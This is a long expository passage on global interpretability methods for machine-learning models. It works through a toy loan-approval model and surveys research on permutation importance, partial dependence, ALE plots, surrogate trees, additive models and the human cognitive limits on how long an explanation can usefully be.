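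It relies on a way of writing the model as a weighted sum of simple terms, each of which depends on a particular group of features. If the outputs are +1 and −1, the squared weights add up to 1, and the relevance of a set S is:

global relevance of S = (1 + sum of the squared weights of all terms that use only features in S) / 2

In the loan model, the term for debt has a squared weight of 9/16, and the other seven terms, including a constant, have 1/16 each. Four terms use no features other than debt and income. These are the constant, debt, income, and the combination of the two. Their squared weights add up to 12/16, which gives a relevance of 0.875, as in the earlier table. The algorithm estimates the large weights by running the model on many chosen inputs, discards features with little influence, and then tries every set of up to k of the remaining features.

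The new algorithm finds interactions that a greedy search, which adds the most useful feature at each step, can miss. In one artificial test, a group of features determined the output only in combination, and the only feature that helped by itself was a distractor. The greedy search picked the distractor and then usually stopped, while the new algorithm found the right set in all 40 runs.

Koriche and Bounia explained small neural networks on nine real data sets with 8 to 20 features and compared the results with the true best set. Their algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs, against 211 for the greedy method. But when the greedy method missed the best set, it fell short by at most 0.018 in relevance, and it took only a fraction of a second. The new algorithm took 4 to 41 minutes per run with five features on the data sets Koriche and Bounia highlight. With yes/no features, raising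 k by one multiplies the number of times the new algorithm must run the model by about four.

The formal guarantee in these tests was loose. The margin was 0.35, which is wide given that the relevance of a yes/no model can never be below 0.5, and the tests used a hundredth of the samples that the theory requires. The good results are therefore mostly evidence of how the algorithm performs in practice.

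The algorithm also assumes that the features are independent and that the user can run the model on any input, as often as needed. A bank can run its own model this way, but an applicant can't. Independence is harder to assume in lending, because income and debt are often related. If they are, the relevance figure gives too much weight to combinations that few real applicants have.

One of the data sets consists of credit applications described by 20 features. The three features that give the best overview of the network trained on it are whether the applicant has no checking account, whether the loan runs for more than 18 months, and whether savings are below 100 Deutschmarks. The overview's relevance is about 0.75, so two random applicants who match on all three features still get different decisions about a quarter of the time. With five features, that rate only falls from 24.7% to 21.7%,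 and five is about the most that people can combine, according to the psychological research that Koriche and Bounia cite. The list of features also doesn't show which values lead to approval. To see that, the reader needs the usual decision for each combination of values, and there are eight combinations with three features and 32 with five.

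## Building a global overview

The main ways of summarising a whole model each show something different about it. Permutation importance ranks features by importance, but doesn't show in which direction each one moves a decision, or for which applicants. Partial dependence plots and accumulated local effects plots show how predictions change, on average, as one feature changes. A surrogate tree condenses the model into a short flowchart. An additive model needs no separate summary, because it consists of graphs that people can read directly.

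### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model performs when one feature turns into noise. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001, but it works for any model. The analyst first measures the model's error on a set of cases. They then shuffle one column of the data, say income, so that each applicant receives a randomly chosen applicant's income while the rest of their file stays the same. The same model, without retraining, predicts again, and the analyst compares the two errors:

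importance of a feature = error after shuffling it − error before shuffling it

The output is a bar chart with one bar per feature.

Error usually means disagreement with actual outcomes, such as who repaid. We have no repayment records for the loan model, so we count changed decisions instead. In a large data set, shuffling debt gives half the applicants a different value. The new value changes the decision for the three quarters of them who have a high income or a long history with the bank, so the importance of debt is 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375. Income affects the decision only for newcomers with low debt, who are a quarter of applicants, so its importance is 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.125. The importance of history is also 0.125, by the same reasoning.

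These scores have no sign. A model that reversed every one of the bank's decisions would get exactly the same three numbers.

### Partial dependence

Jerome Friedman's partial dependence plot, also from 2001, adds the direction. To find the point for "high income", the analyst gives every applicant a high income, leaves their other features alone, and averages the model's predictions:

partial dependence of feature j at value v = average of f(x) over all cases x, with feature j set to v

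Repeating this for each value gives a curve or, for a yes/no feature, two points. The loan model's approval rate would be 0.75 if every applicant had low debt and 0 if every applicant had high debt. It would be 0.5 if every applicant had a high income and 0.25 if every applicant had a low one. The figures for history are the same as for income.

Neither method shows that a high income and a long history can substitute for each other. A second bank might approve everyone with low debt, but approve people with high debt only if they have both a high income and a long history. At that bank, neither feature could substitute for the other.

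| | Our bank: L and (H or C) | Second bank: L or (H and C) |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance of debt | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Permutation importance of income, and of history | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Approval rate with low debt / high debt | 0.75 / 0 | 1 / 0.25 |
| Approval rate with high income / low income | 0.5 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.5 |
| Approval rate with high income and long history | 0.5 | 1 |
| Approval rate with only one of the two | 0.5 | 0.5 |
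| Approval rate with neither | 0 | 0.5 |

The two banks have identical permutation importances. The gaps between their partial dependence points are identical too: low debt adds 0.75 at both banks and a high income adds 0.25. Only the levels differ, since the second bank approves more people, and that difference disappears if the analyst centres each curve on zero. (With only eight profiles, a patient reader could work out our bank's rule from the uncentred levels. In general that isn't possible for larger models.)

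The last three rows, a partial dependence plot for two features at once, do differ between the banks. At our bank, either a high income or a long history raises the approval rate from 0 to 0.5, and having both adds nothing. But somebody has to think of plotting that pair, and a model with 20 features has 190 pairs.

Opposite effects can also cancel completely in an average. Suppose a third bank approves people who have a high income or a long history but not both. Its partial dependence for income is flat at 0.5, even though changing an applicant's income would reverse the decision in every case. Permutation importance detects the effect (income scores 0.5), so a feature with high importance and a flat curve deserves a closer look.

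The most direct check is to draw individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show one line per applicant instead of the average. At the third bank, half the lines rise from refusal to approval and half fall. At our bank, a quarter of the income lines rise from refusal to approval and the rest are flat, so the average gain of 0.25 doesn't describe any applicant. If the lines fall into distinct groups, regional methods can split the data into parts where the lines look alike and draw a separate curve for each.

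### Correlated features

Both methods run the model on made-up cases, some of which may be impossible. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that if a model uses sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men about as often as pregnant women. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate, and its predictions for them may be close to arbitrary.

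Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 cases in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five of the features had a weight of 1. Two of these had a correlation setting of 0.9, and the other three were independent. Permutation importance should have ranked all five equally. For random forests and neural networks, it ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. It ranked the features correctly for a linear regression, which extrapolates in a straight line, because the simulated relationship was also linear.

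In a random forest, shuffling one of two correlated features moves a case into a region with no training cases, for example where one feature is large and the other is small. Each tree then predicts the average from whichever neighbouring region its splits connect to the empty one. The forest's prediction changes, so the feature looks important even if it has no effect on the outcome.

The distortion can be very large. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to a data set of Boston house values. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots gave that feature an importance of about 220. The variance of the house values is about 84, so if the score is in squared error, the model with shuffled data did far worse than guessing the average value for every house. Shapley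 values, which rely on similar made-up cases, had the same problem. One house with a predicted value of 6.0 got a Shapley value of 448 for its tax rate.

To fix this, they shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. They first convert each feature to a standard bell-curve scale so that the new values will stay within the observed range. They then predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, add them back and convert the result to the original scale. With this method, the zoning feature's importance fell from 220 to 0.72, and tax rate and access to highways ranked highest. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, so the size of the problem depends on the model as well as the data.

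But *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that restricted shuffling can seriously underestimate importance when features are highly correlated. In the earlier bank example, nearly everyone with low debt owns a home. Because home ownership already predicts debt, restricted shuffling hardly changes its values, so debt gets a score near zero even if the model uses nothing else. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) raises the opposite problem with ordinary permutation importance, proving that a feature's score needn't shrink even when another feature duplicates it.

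I think much of this disagreement comes from two different questions.

To find out whether the model uses debt, an auditor needs the ordinary score or a direct test on realistic cases. The restricted score measures what debt adds to everything else on file, so a bank needs it when deciding whether it could stop collecting debt records.

Extrapolation also affects a model's confidence. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) shows mathematically that importance scores get worse when a model is badly calibrated on altered inputs, so that its predicted probabilities don't match how often it is right.

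### Accumulated local effects

*Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016) introduces accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, which are designed to show a variable's effect as a curve without extrapolation. Consider a model that predicts apartment prices from size and number of rooms. Partial dependence at 30 square metres includes predictions for 30-square-metre apartments with six rooms. Averaging predictions only over apartments of about that size avoids this problem, but it mixes the effect of size with the effects of everything related to size, including the number of rooms.

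ALE measures small changes to real apartments instead:

1. Divide the range of sizes into intervals, usually with about the same number of apartments in each. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), a rule-based prediction method, uses 20.
2. For each apartment in an interval, run the model at the interval's lower edge and again at its upper edge, leaving the other features alone, and take the difference.
3. Average the differences within each interval.
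4. Add up the averages from left to right, then subtract a constant so that the curve averages zero.

ALE of feature j at value v = (sum, over the intervals up to v, of the average change in f across the interval) − constant

If the average change in predicted price is 18,000 euros between 95 and 100 square metres and 15,000 between 100 and 105, the curve rises by 33,000 between 95 and 105. Each difference compares an apartment with a slightly altered copy, so the number of rooms stays fixed and the model doesn't have to predict a price for a tiny apartment with six rooms. ALE also takes little computation, since each apartment goes through the model only twice.

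Both ALE and partial dependence recover the true shape of each feature's effect on the prediction if the model has no interactions. ALE averages over any interactions that exist. For the loan model, it gives the same gaps as partial dependence, 0.75 and 0.25, and doesn't show substitution either. The left end of an ALE curve also comes from small apartments and the right end from large ones, so the whole curve may not describe any single apartment. Unordered categories, such as occupation, must be given an order before ALE can be used.

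These curves can be drawn from the training data or from data the model hasn't seen. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared the two on artificial problems where they knew the true curves. Training data added no noticeable bias, even for deliberately overfitted models. Using a small validation set was worse because it made the curves noisier, especially for ALE, where each interval then contains few cases. In one test with an overfitted model, the variance of an ALE curve was 4.66 on validation data, 1.02 on training data and 0.66 with cross-validation, which here means averaging the curves from five models, each trained on a different four fifths of the data.

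That average is useful to someone studying the data. An auditor should be more careful with it, because the bank's model may not be one of the five.

### Surrogate trees

A surrogate tree can show interactions that single-feature curves hide. The analyst runs the model on a large set of inputs and trains a small decision tree to predict the model's outputs rather than the real outcomes. They then measure the tree's fidelity to the model on held-out inputs.

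With one split, the best tree for the loan model is the earlier surrogate, "approve anyone with low debt". With three splits, the tree reproduces the model exactly:

- High debt: refuse.
- Low debt and high income: approve.
- Low debt, low income and long history: approve.
- Low debt, low income and new customer: refuse.

The tree shows that a long history makes up for a low income. But it could equally well have split on history before income, and a reader might take the order to mean that income matters more.

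Larger models rarely fit into four lines. According to *LIMEtree* (2020), a tree guaranteed to match the model exactly on d yes/no features can need 2ᵈ endpoints, one for every combination of values. A tree short enough to read will therefore usually make some errors, and those errors may mostly affect one group.

The surrogate "approve anyone with low debt" disagrees with the model only on our refused applicant, who has a low income. This lowers its fidelity for low-income applicants and also hides a difference in approval rates. The model approves 50% of high-income applicants and 25% of low-income applicants, while the surrogate approves 50% of both. An auditor who read only the surrogate would conclude that income does not affect anyone's chances of approval.

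Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that this relationship holds in general. The surrogate's error in the gap between two groups' approval rates equals the difference between its average errors for the groups, counting wrongful approvals as +1 and wrongful refusals as −1. In the example, the average error is 0.25 for low-income applicants and 0 for high-income ones, which accounts for the whole missing gap. They also tested four explanation methods, including global surrogates, on data about income, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups defined by sex or race, and for disadvantaged groups it was up to 21% below the average. Giving more weight in training to the groups with lower fidelity narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not close them.

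Another option is to build several surrogates. *Interpretable Summaries of Black Box Incident Triaging with Subgroup Discovery* (2021) divided its cases into 25 explicitly described groups and fitted a simple model to each. Fidelity was much better than with a single global surrogate and close to that of 2,000 separate local models. But the reader has to read 25 models instead of one.

### Additive models and the asthma case

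An additive model gives each feature its own graph and adds up the results:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

The graphs can have any shape, and together they are the model itself, so they represent it exactly. Statisticians call this a generalized additive model, or GAM. A variant called GA²M adds a few terms for pairs of features, which people can read as heat maps.

The loan model has an exact additive version. An applicant gets two points for low debt, one for a high income and one for a long history, and the model approves anyone with at least three. This version shows that income and history are worth the same, and that a low-debt applicant needs only one of them. The third bank's rule (a high income or a long history but not both) can't be written this way without a term for the combination of income and history, because a high income would have to add points for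 some applicants and subtract them for others.

The best-known case for additive models began with a large American project in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how the project tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

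The rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A model that used this pattern to send asthma patients home would have denied them the care that had lowered their death rate. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

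Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M, with 46 features and 10 pair terms, on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. This time there was little reason to prefer an unreadable model. The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. For readmission, the AUC compares patients who returned to hospital within 30 days with those who did not.

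| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Testing for accuracy couldn't have exposed the asthma problem. The test patients came from the same records, so those with asthma had also received intensive care, and predicting a low risk for them was correct. The prediction would go wrong only when a hospital used it to decide who got that care. A local explanation might have revealed the pattern, but only if someone had happened to pick a patient with asthma and thought the result applied to other patients too. The overview showed the pattern for all patients, and any doctor could recognise it as strange. It had to include the direction of the effect, because a permutation importance chart would have shown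 only how much asthma mattered.

The doctors still had to supply the explanation, and readers can only spot patterns that conflict with something they know. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same problem there but hadn't confirmed it.

Fixing the model also takes judgment. Deleting the asthma term gives patients with asthma an average risk, which *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) calls a conservative edit, since their true risk without special care is arguably higher. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that asthma would probably raise the predicted risk if the researchers retrained the model with an added feature for the care each patient received.

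### Equally accurate models

Even a perfect overview of one model may not hold for another model trained on the same data. At the bank where low debt and home ownership almost always go together, one analyst's model might use only debt and another's only home ownership. Both would be about equally accurate, but their importance charts would have nothing in common.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose reporting a range of importances. They start with a reference model and collect every model of a chosen type whose expected error is at most a small amount higher, which they call the Rashomon set. For each one, they calculate its reliance on a feature:

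model reliance = error with the feature scrambled / error without scrambling

A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the error. The range runs from the lowest value in the set to the highest. At the bank with the homeowners, the range for debt would start at about 1, so an analyst couldn't claim that accurate predictions require debt records.

Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect COMPAS, so they used public records from Broward County, Florida, to study models that predicted its scores well. They concluded that race, sex and features that stand in for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their accurate models used those features as much as COMPAS did, which nobody outside the company can check.

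The range is practical to calculate for linear models and some others, but their paper left neural networks as an open problem. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that importance measures for a Rashomon set can be unstable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023) suggest an easier check, fitting several different kinds of model to see whether they agree.

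How much the Rashomon effect matters depends on what the overview is for. If a bank's model uses debt, an overview that lists debt as a factor is correct, even if other models don't use it. The effect is a problem for a scientist who wants to conclude that debt matters in the world, or for a bank that reuses last year's overview after retraining its model.

### Several summaries of one model

Two summaries of the same model can disagree as well. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers and found that all of them ranked features by average absolute score across individual predictions, typically using SHAP. They then showed seven of them that ranking for a model, followed by three more rankings based on the same scores. One used the full range of a feature's scores, one used the range without the top and bottom 5%, and one used the share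 of cases in which the feature was among the top three.

For a model predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, capital gains came third in the usual ranking by average score, with 0.73 against 0.43 for hours worked. But capital gains were among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. A few people with very large scores pulled up the average. For a similar reason, capital losses came eighth by average and second by range.

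After seeing all four rankings, the developers became less sure that they understood the model. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, since the first ranking had made the developers overconfident. Five of the seven said they would investigate features on which the rankings disagreed, and one found blood pressure readings that were too low to be realistic. The developers also worried that comparing rankings would take too long to be practical at work, although the study didn't measure the time. The study had only seven participants, and all of them saw the single ranking first, so some of the doubt may have come from answering the same questions twice.

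### A checklist for global overviews

- Decide whether the overview is about one model or about the world. If it is about the world, compare several equally accurate models.
- Check which features are correlated before shuffling anything. Where correlations are strong, use ALE plots for curves, and report importance with and without restricted shuffling.
- Draw individual lines behind the most important curves, and plot together any pair of features that might replace each other.
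- Report a surrogate's fidelity separately for each group that the decision affects, and read some of the cases it gets wrong.
- Repeat the calculation with new shuffles or samples, and show how much the results vary.
- Show the direction of each effect to somebody who knows the subject, and ask what looks wrong.

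## How much of an overview a reader can use

A global overview can pass every check on that list and still be too long to use. Limits on length, such as the five features that Koriche and Bounia mention, come from psychology experiments unrelated to machine learning. Some of those experiments measured something that hardly matters for a page of text.

### Seven items, or four

The number seven comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which reviewed two kinds of experiment. In one, people were given a single stimulus and had to say which member of a known set it was. Listeners never confused two or three tones, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more, and could reliably sort tones into only about six classes. People could distinguish about five levels of loudness, about four levels of saltiness, and 10 to 15 positions of a pointer on a line. In the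 other, people heard a list once, at one item per second, and could repeat back about nine binary digits or five one-syllable words.

Miller called it a mistake to treat the limits on judgment and memory as the same limit. The amount of information limits people's judgments of single stimuli, whereas the number of items limits their memory for lists. Miller suspected that the recurrence of the number seven was a coincidence.

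Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, puts the memory limit lower, at three to five items and about four on average. Cowan considered only experiments that kept people from rehearsing or grouping the items, for example by making them keep repeating one word while the list appeared. Cowan also excluded experiments in which the display stayed visible during recall, because people could look at the items again.

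Readers can look back at a written explanation, and people who can look back hold very little in memory. In *Regulating Memory Use*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to copy six tilted bars from one part of a screen to another, looking back at the originals as often as they liked. On average, they placed only 1.4 bars per look when the originals were close by and 1.6 when the originals were further away. People with a larger memory capacity did not place more.

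So neither seven nor four limits the length of a page. Memory matters more when people read an overview once and then work without it, as a new branch manager might after a briefing.

### Variables that interact

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford's team at the University of Queensland asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, testing a limit that applies even when all the information stays in view. According to the University of Queensland (2005), the participants were 30 academics, who completed written descriptions with the bar graphs beside them. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

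This suggests that the number of features in an overview matters less than the number a reader has to combine at once. A reader can study an additive model's 20 graphs one at a time, because each graph means the same thing whatever the others show. If five features interact in a rule, the reader has to consider them all together. The loan model's rule combines three features, which is within the limit, at least for academics.

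Readers may not notice when they exceed the limit. The Queensland researchers warned that an overloaded worker "may revert to a simplified version of the task". A reader who does this with an overview has built their own surrogate, whose fidelity nobody has measured.

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, describe two ways people cope. One is segmentation, which means splitting a task into steps small enough to handle separately. With the surrogate tree for the loan model, a clerk can check an applicant's debt, then income, then history, thinking about only one test at a time. But the clerk could process a hundred files this way without realising that a high income and a long history are interchangeable.

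### Chunks and names

The other way is chunking, which means treating several items as one. Cowan defines a chunk as a collection of concepts that are strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. The letters fbicbsibmirs are 12 items to most people, but four to someone who recognises the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS. In an explanation, a cognitive chunk is anything the reader handles as one item, whether a raw feature or a named combination of features.

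Grouping items can help people remember many more of them. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026) found that people efficiently recalled organised sets of up to 12 items, and it cites a man who could repeat about 80 digits after a year of practice.

But new chunks take effort to use at first. In an experiment Miller describes, Sidney Smith taught 20 people to rename groups of binary digits (101 became 5, for example). After five or ten minutes of study, everyone could remember more binary digits than before, but fewer than their memory for the new names predicted. Miller thought the translation has to be almost automatic, or people lose the next group while still translating the last one. Smith then drilled himself on the codes and could remember about 40 binary digits.

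A chunk also hides its contents. *Planning Following Stroke* gives the example of speed, which is distance divided by time but appears on a dial as a single pointer position. The dial is enough for a driver who needs only the current speed, but it doesn't show how speed would change if the same journey took longer.

Suppose the bank's staff already call anyone with a high income or a long history "established". The loan model's rule then becomes "approve established applicants with low debt", which has two chunks instead of three and suits a manager well. But our refused applicant would learn only that they aren't established. They need the definition of the word to see that a higher income would be enough.

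### Timing readers on sets of rules

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much these things burden a reader. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand, in the style of a machine-learning system, and kept them on screen while people answered questions. The rules described which foods an alien would like or which medicines would suit it, so that people couldn't rely on prior knowledge. One rule recommended dairy or vegetables if the weather was rainy and the alien was grumpy, or if the alien was calm.

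Participants did three tasks. In forward simulation, where people predict a model's output from what they have learned about it, participants chose a food or medicine that satisfied the rules. In the verification task, they checked whether a given recommendation was consistent with the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed.

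Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, varying three aspects of the rules in each of the two invented domains. They recruited 900 people through Amazon's online task marketplace and kept 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. The table shows how much longer people took to reach a correct answer.

| Change to the rules | Range tested | Extra time, foods | Extra time, medicines |
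|---|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 2 to 10 rules | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each rule's recommendation | 2 or 5 terms | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more new concept | 1 to 5 concepts | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 2 to 5 appearances | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

Of these changes, only adding new concepts (combinations of conditions that recurred in the rules) had a statistically significant effect in both domains. Adding rules and lengthening recommendations each had a significant effect in one domain, and repeating conditions had no significant effect in either. Lage and colleagues note that designers of rule-learning algorithms have tried to avoid repeated conditions, and suggest that they should worry more about length and new concepts.

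When a recurring combination had its own name and definition, people took 8 seconds longer with foods and 13 seconds longer with medicines than when each rule spelled the combination out. The researchers had expected them to be faster. The definitions added three lines on average, which at about a second per line explains only part of the delay. The names were also unfamiliar, and readers had little chance to get used to them because every question was about a different alien. Smith's volunteers had the same trouble with their new codes.

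The table makes the comparison between concepts and rules look more even than it is. Readers could skip a rule that didn't apply, but they needed every concept to reach the answer. Some of the six seconds may therefore be time spent on a step that readers couldn't skip.

None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. That isn't much reassurance about long explanations, because the participants had passed a screening test, had been told to put accuracy before speed, and could take as long as they wanted. Time limits greatly reduced accuracy in pilot studies, and an operator with a queue of cases probably works under conditions closer to those.

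The task also made a large difference. Counterfactual questions took about 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and people got more of them wrong. Refused applicants ask a counterfactual question when they ask what would change the decision, so a set of rules that works for a clerk may be a poor explanation to send to an applicant.

### When people can see the model's weights

A short explanation can help people predict a model's output (forward simulation) and still make them worse at another task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues showed this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), through four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model.

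The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups, one of which had no model. The other four groups saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, except for two unusual apartments, the same predictions. These groups differed in whether their model used two features or all eight, and in whether they could see its weights. The two-feature model with visible weights added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount.

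For each apartment, people first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The group with the open two-feature model guessed the model's predictions best. The group with the open eight-feature model guessed them worst, behind even the groups who couldn't see any weights, although Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison.

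Although people could predict the simple model, their own estimates were no closer to its predictions than other people's estimates were to those of the hidden eight-feature model. On typical apartments, people would have done better on average by copying the model.

The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. Each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three, so the model overpriced them. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups moved away from the model's price by similar amounts, but those who saw the weights still made worse estimates of the real price. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave similar results.

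One possible reason is that people studying the weights overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. Another is that they had just written down a good guess at the model's inflated price, which may have pulled up their own estimate. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, and showing the weights no longer did any harm, which fits both explanations.

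The fourth experiment removed the guessing step. All 800 participants used two-feature models, and half were warned that the odd apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who got no warning, people who could see the weights did worse, as before. The difference between open and hidden models was no longer significant when the warning was shown, although seeing the weights may still have been a small disadvantage on the more extreme apartment (p = .10).

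Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. If they are right, very little information can overload a reader, because the harm appeared with a model that had only two weights. Shortening the explanation would hardly have helped, but a warning about the particular case did. The experiments used one kind of model and tested members of the public. An experienced estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms anyway.

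### The case for longer explanations

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) found in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* that a medium-sized explanation did not work best, contrary to what they expected. They distinguish soundness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth"). "Debt matters most" is a sound but incomplete overview of the loan model. "Approve people with low debt and refuse everyone else" covers every applicant but is less sound, because it is wrong for one profile.

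The 17 participants, none with a background in computer science, listened to songs chosen by a recommender made of 100 decision trees and read explanations on paper. The soundest explanation showed a sample of those trees, a less sound one showed a single tree that imitated them, and the least sound showed a tree with only one test. The more complete versions listed more of the similar listeners behind each choice of artist and added a measure of certainty. The most complete also had a flowchart of the whole process.

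After each song, a researcher asked participants why the system had recommended it. People who saw the soundest and most complete explanations gave the best accounts of how the system worked and earned three of the four highest scores. People who saw sound but incomplete explanations gave some of the worst accounts. Completeness also made people more willing to put in the effort. Those who saw complete but simplified explanations rated the benefits highest relative to the effort, but this group also included the three people who trusted their explanations least. One of them couldn't understand why the system kept using loudness and nothing else.

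Kulesza and colleagues recommend explanations that are both sound and complete. If readers won't spend the time that takes, the researchers would sacrifice soundness first. That seems reasonable for music recommendations but riskier for a bank, where an unsound explanation can lead an applicant to fix the wrong thing.

The study had only four or five people per group, so it can't establish much about averages. Its scores counted correct statements minus incorrect ones, which measured how well people could describe the system, not whether they could predict its choices. A researcher also questioned the participants in sessions of up to two hours. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid people $2.50 to price apartments, and their most detailed explanation did worst. An auditor is probably more like the participants in the first study, and a busy operator more like those in the second.

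Lage and colleagues cite work by Allahyari and Lavesson and by Elomaa as finding that larger models can sometimes be easier to interpret. One possible reason, suggested by the listener's complaint about loudness, is that readers find it hard to believe a model that ignores everything they consider relevant. But participants in Sivaprasad and colleagues' heart-disease study made more errors with larger trees. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) found that people were comfortable using summaries, but that this didn't mean the summaries were adequate. It also found that detailed explanations helped more in stages than all at once.

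### Building the limit into the method

Some methods limit the reader's effort while they construct the explanation. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, do this for additive models, whose graphs can be too numerous or too wiggly to take in. They count the visual chunks in each graph. A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points, which divide it into three chunks. A straight line needs no graph, so a single bar can show its slope. The estimated effort is then:

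cognitive load ∝ chunks in curved graphs + α × number of straight-line graphs + β × number of bars

Abdul and colleagues set the weights α and β by timing people as they read and memorised the charts. Their algorithm smooths the curves, turns some into straight lines and removes some features, and is designed to lose as little accuracy as possible. It produces a range of versions with different loads and accuracies, from which a designer can choose.

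In a study of 398 people, they compared selected versions with a full additive model and a simple linear one. They report that their method can lower cognitive load without losing accuracy, or raise accuracy without adding load. Besides reading speed, the tests covered how well people remembered an explanation and could apply it to new cases, according to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*. Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, followed up with 57 participants and a similar measure, the number of peaks and troughs in a curve. But they measured perceived load, which shows how hard a graph seems and not whether people read it correctly.

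An algorithm that simplifies a model while trying to keep it accurate could remove a feature that affects few people, because such a feature adds little to overall accuracy. If few of the pneumonia patients had asthma, the graph that doctors most needed to check might be among the first removed. The load formula also has no term for interactions, which overwhelmed the academics in Halford's study.

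The usual approach for rules is to cap their number and the number of conditions in each. The two caps depend on each other. The table shows the best that capped rules can do on the loan model if every rule leads to approval and the model refuses everyone else.

| Caps | A best set of rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, one condition | Low debt | 87.5% |
| One rule, any number of conditions | Low debt and high income | 87.5% |
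| Any number of rules, one condition each | Low debt | 87.5% |
| Two rules, two conditions each | Low debt and high income; low debt and long history | 100% |

An analyst who relaxed only one cap would see no improvement and might conclude that a longer explanation would not help. The number of conditions needed also depends on the form of the rules. Two rules for refusal, one for high debt and one for low income combined with a new account, reproduce the model exactly with three conditions instead of four.

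### Sizing an overview

This research suggests a procedure for choosing how long an overview should be, but it doesn't give a single right length. In this example, the reader is a new branch manager who needs to know how the loan model treats applicants.

1. Set a size based on the reader's task. Find out how much time the manager has and whether the overview will be in front of them when they use it. If it will, limit the number of features that interact in any one statement to three, or four at most. If the manager has to remember it, start with about four chunks in total.
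2. Measure fidelity at that size and at sizes slightly above and below it, changing the number of rules and their length together. If the overview is a list of features, measure its relevance instead. As with any surrogate, report fidelity separately for each income group.
3. Name the combinations the reader already knows. "Established" saves effort only if the manager uses the word, which the analyst can find out by asking. If nobody uses it, spell the combination out.
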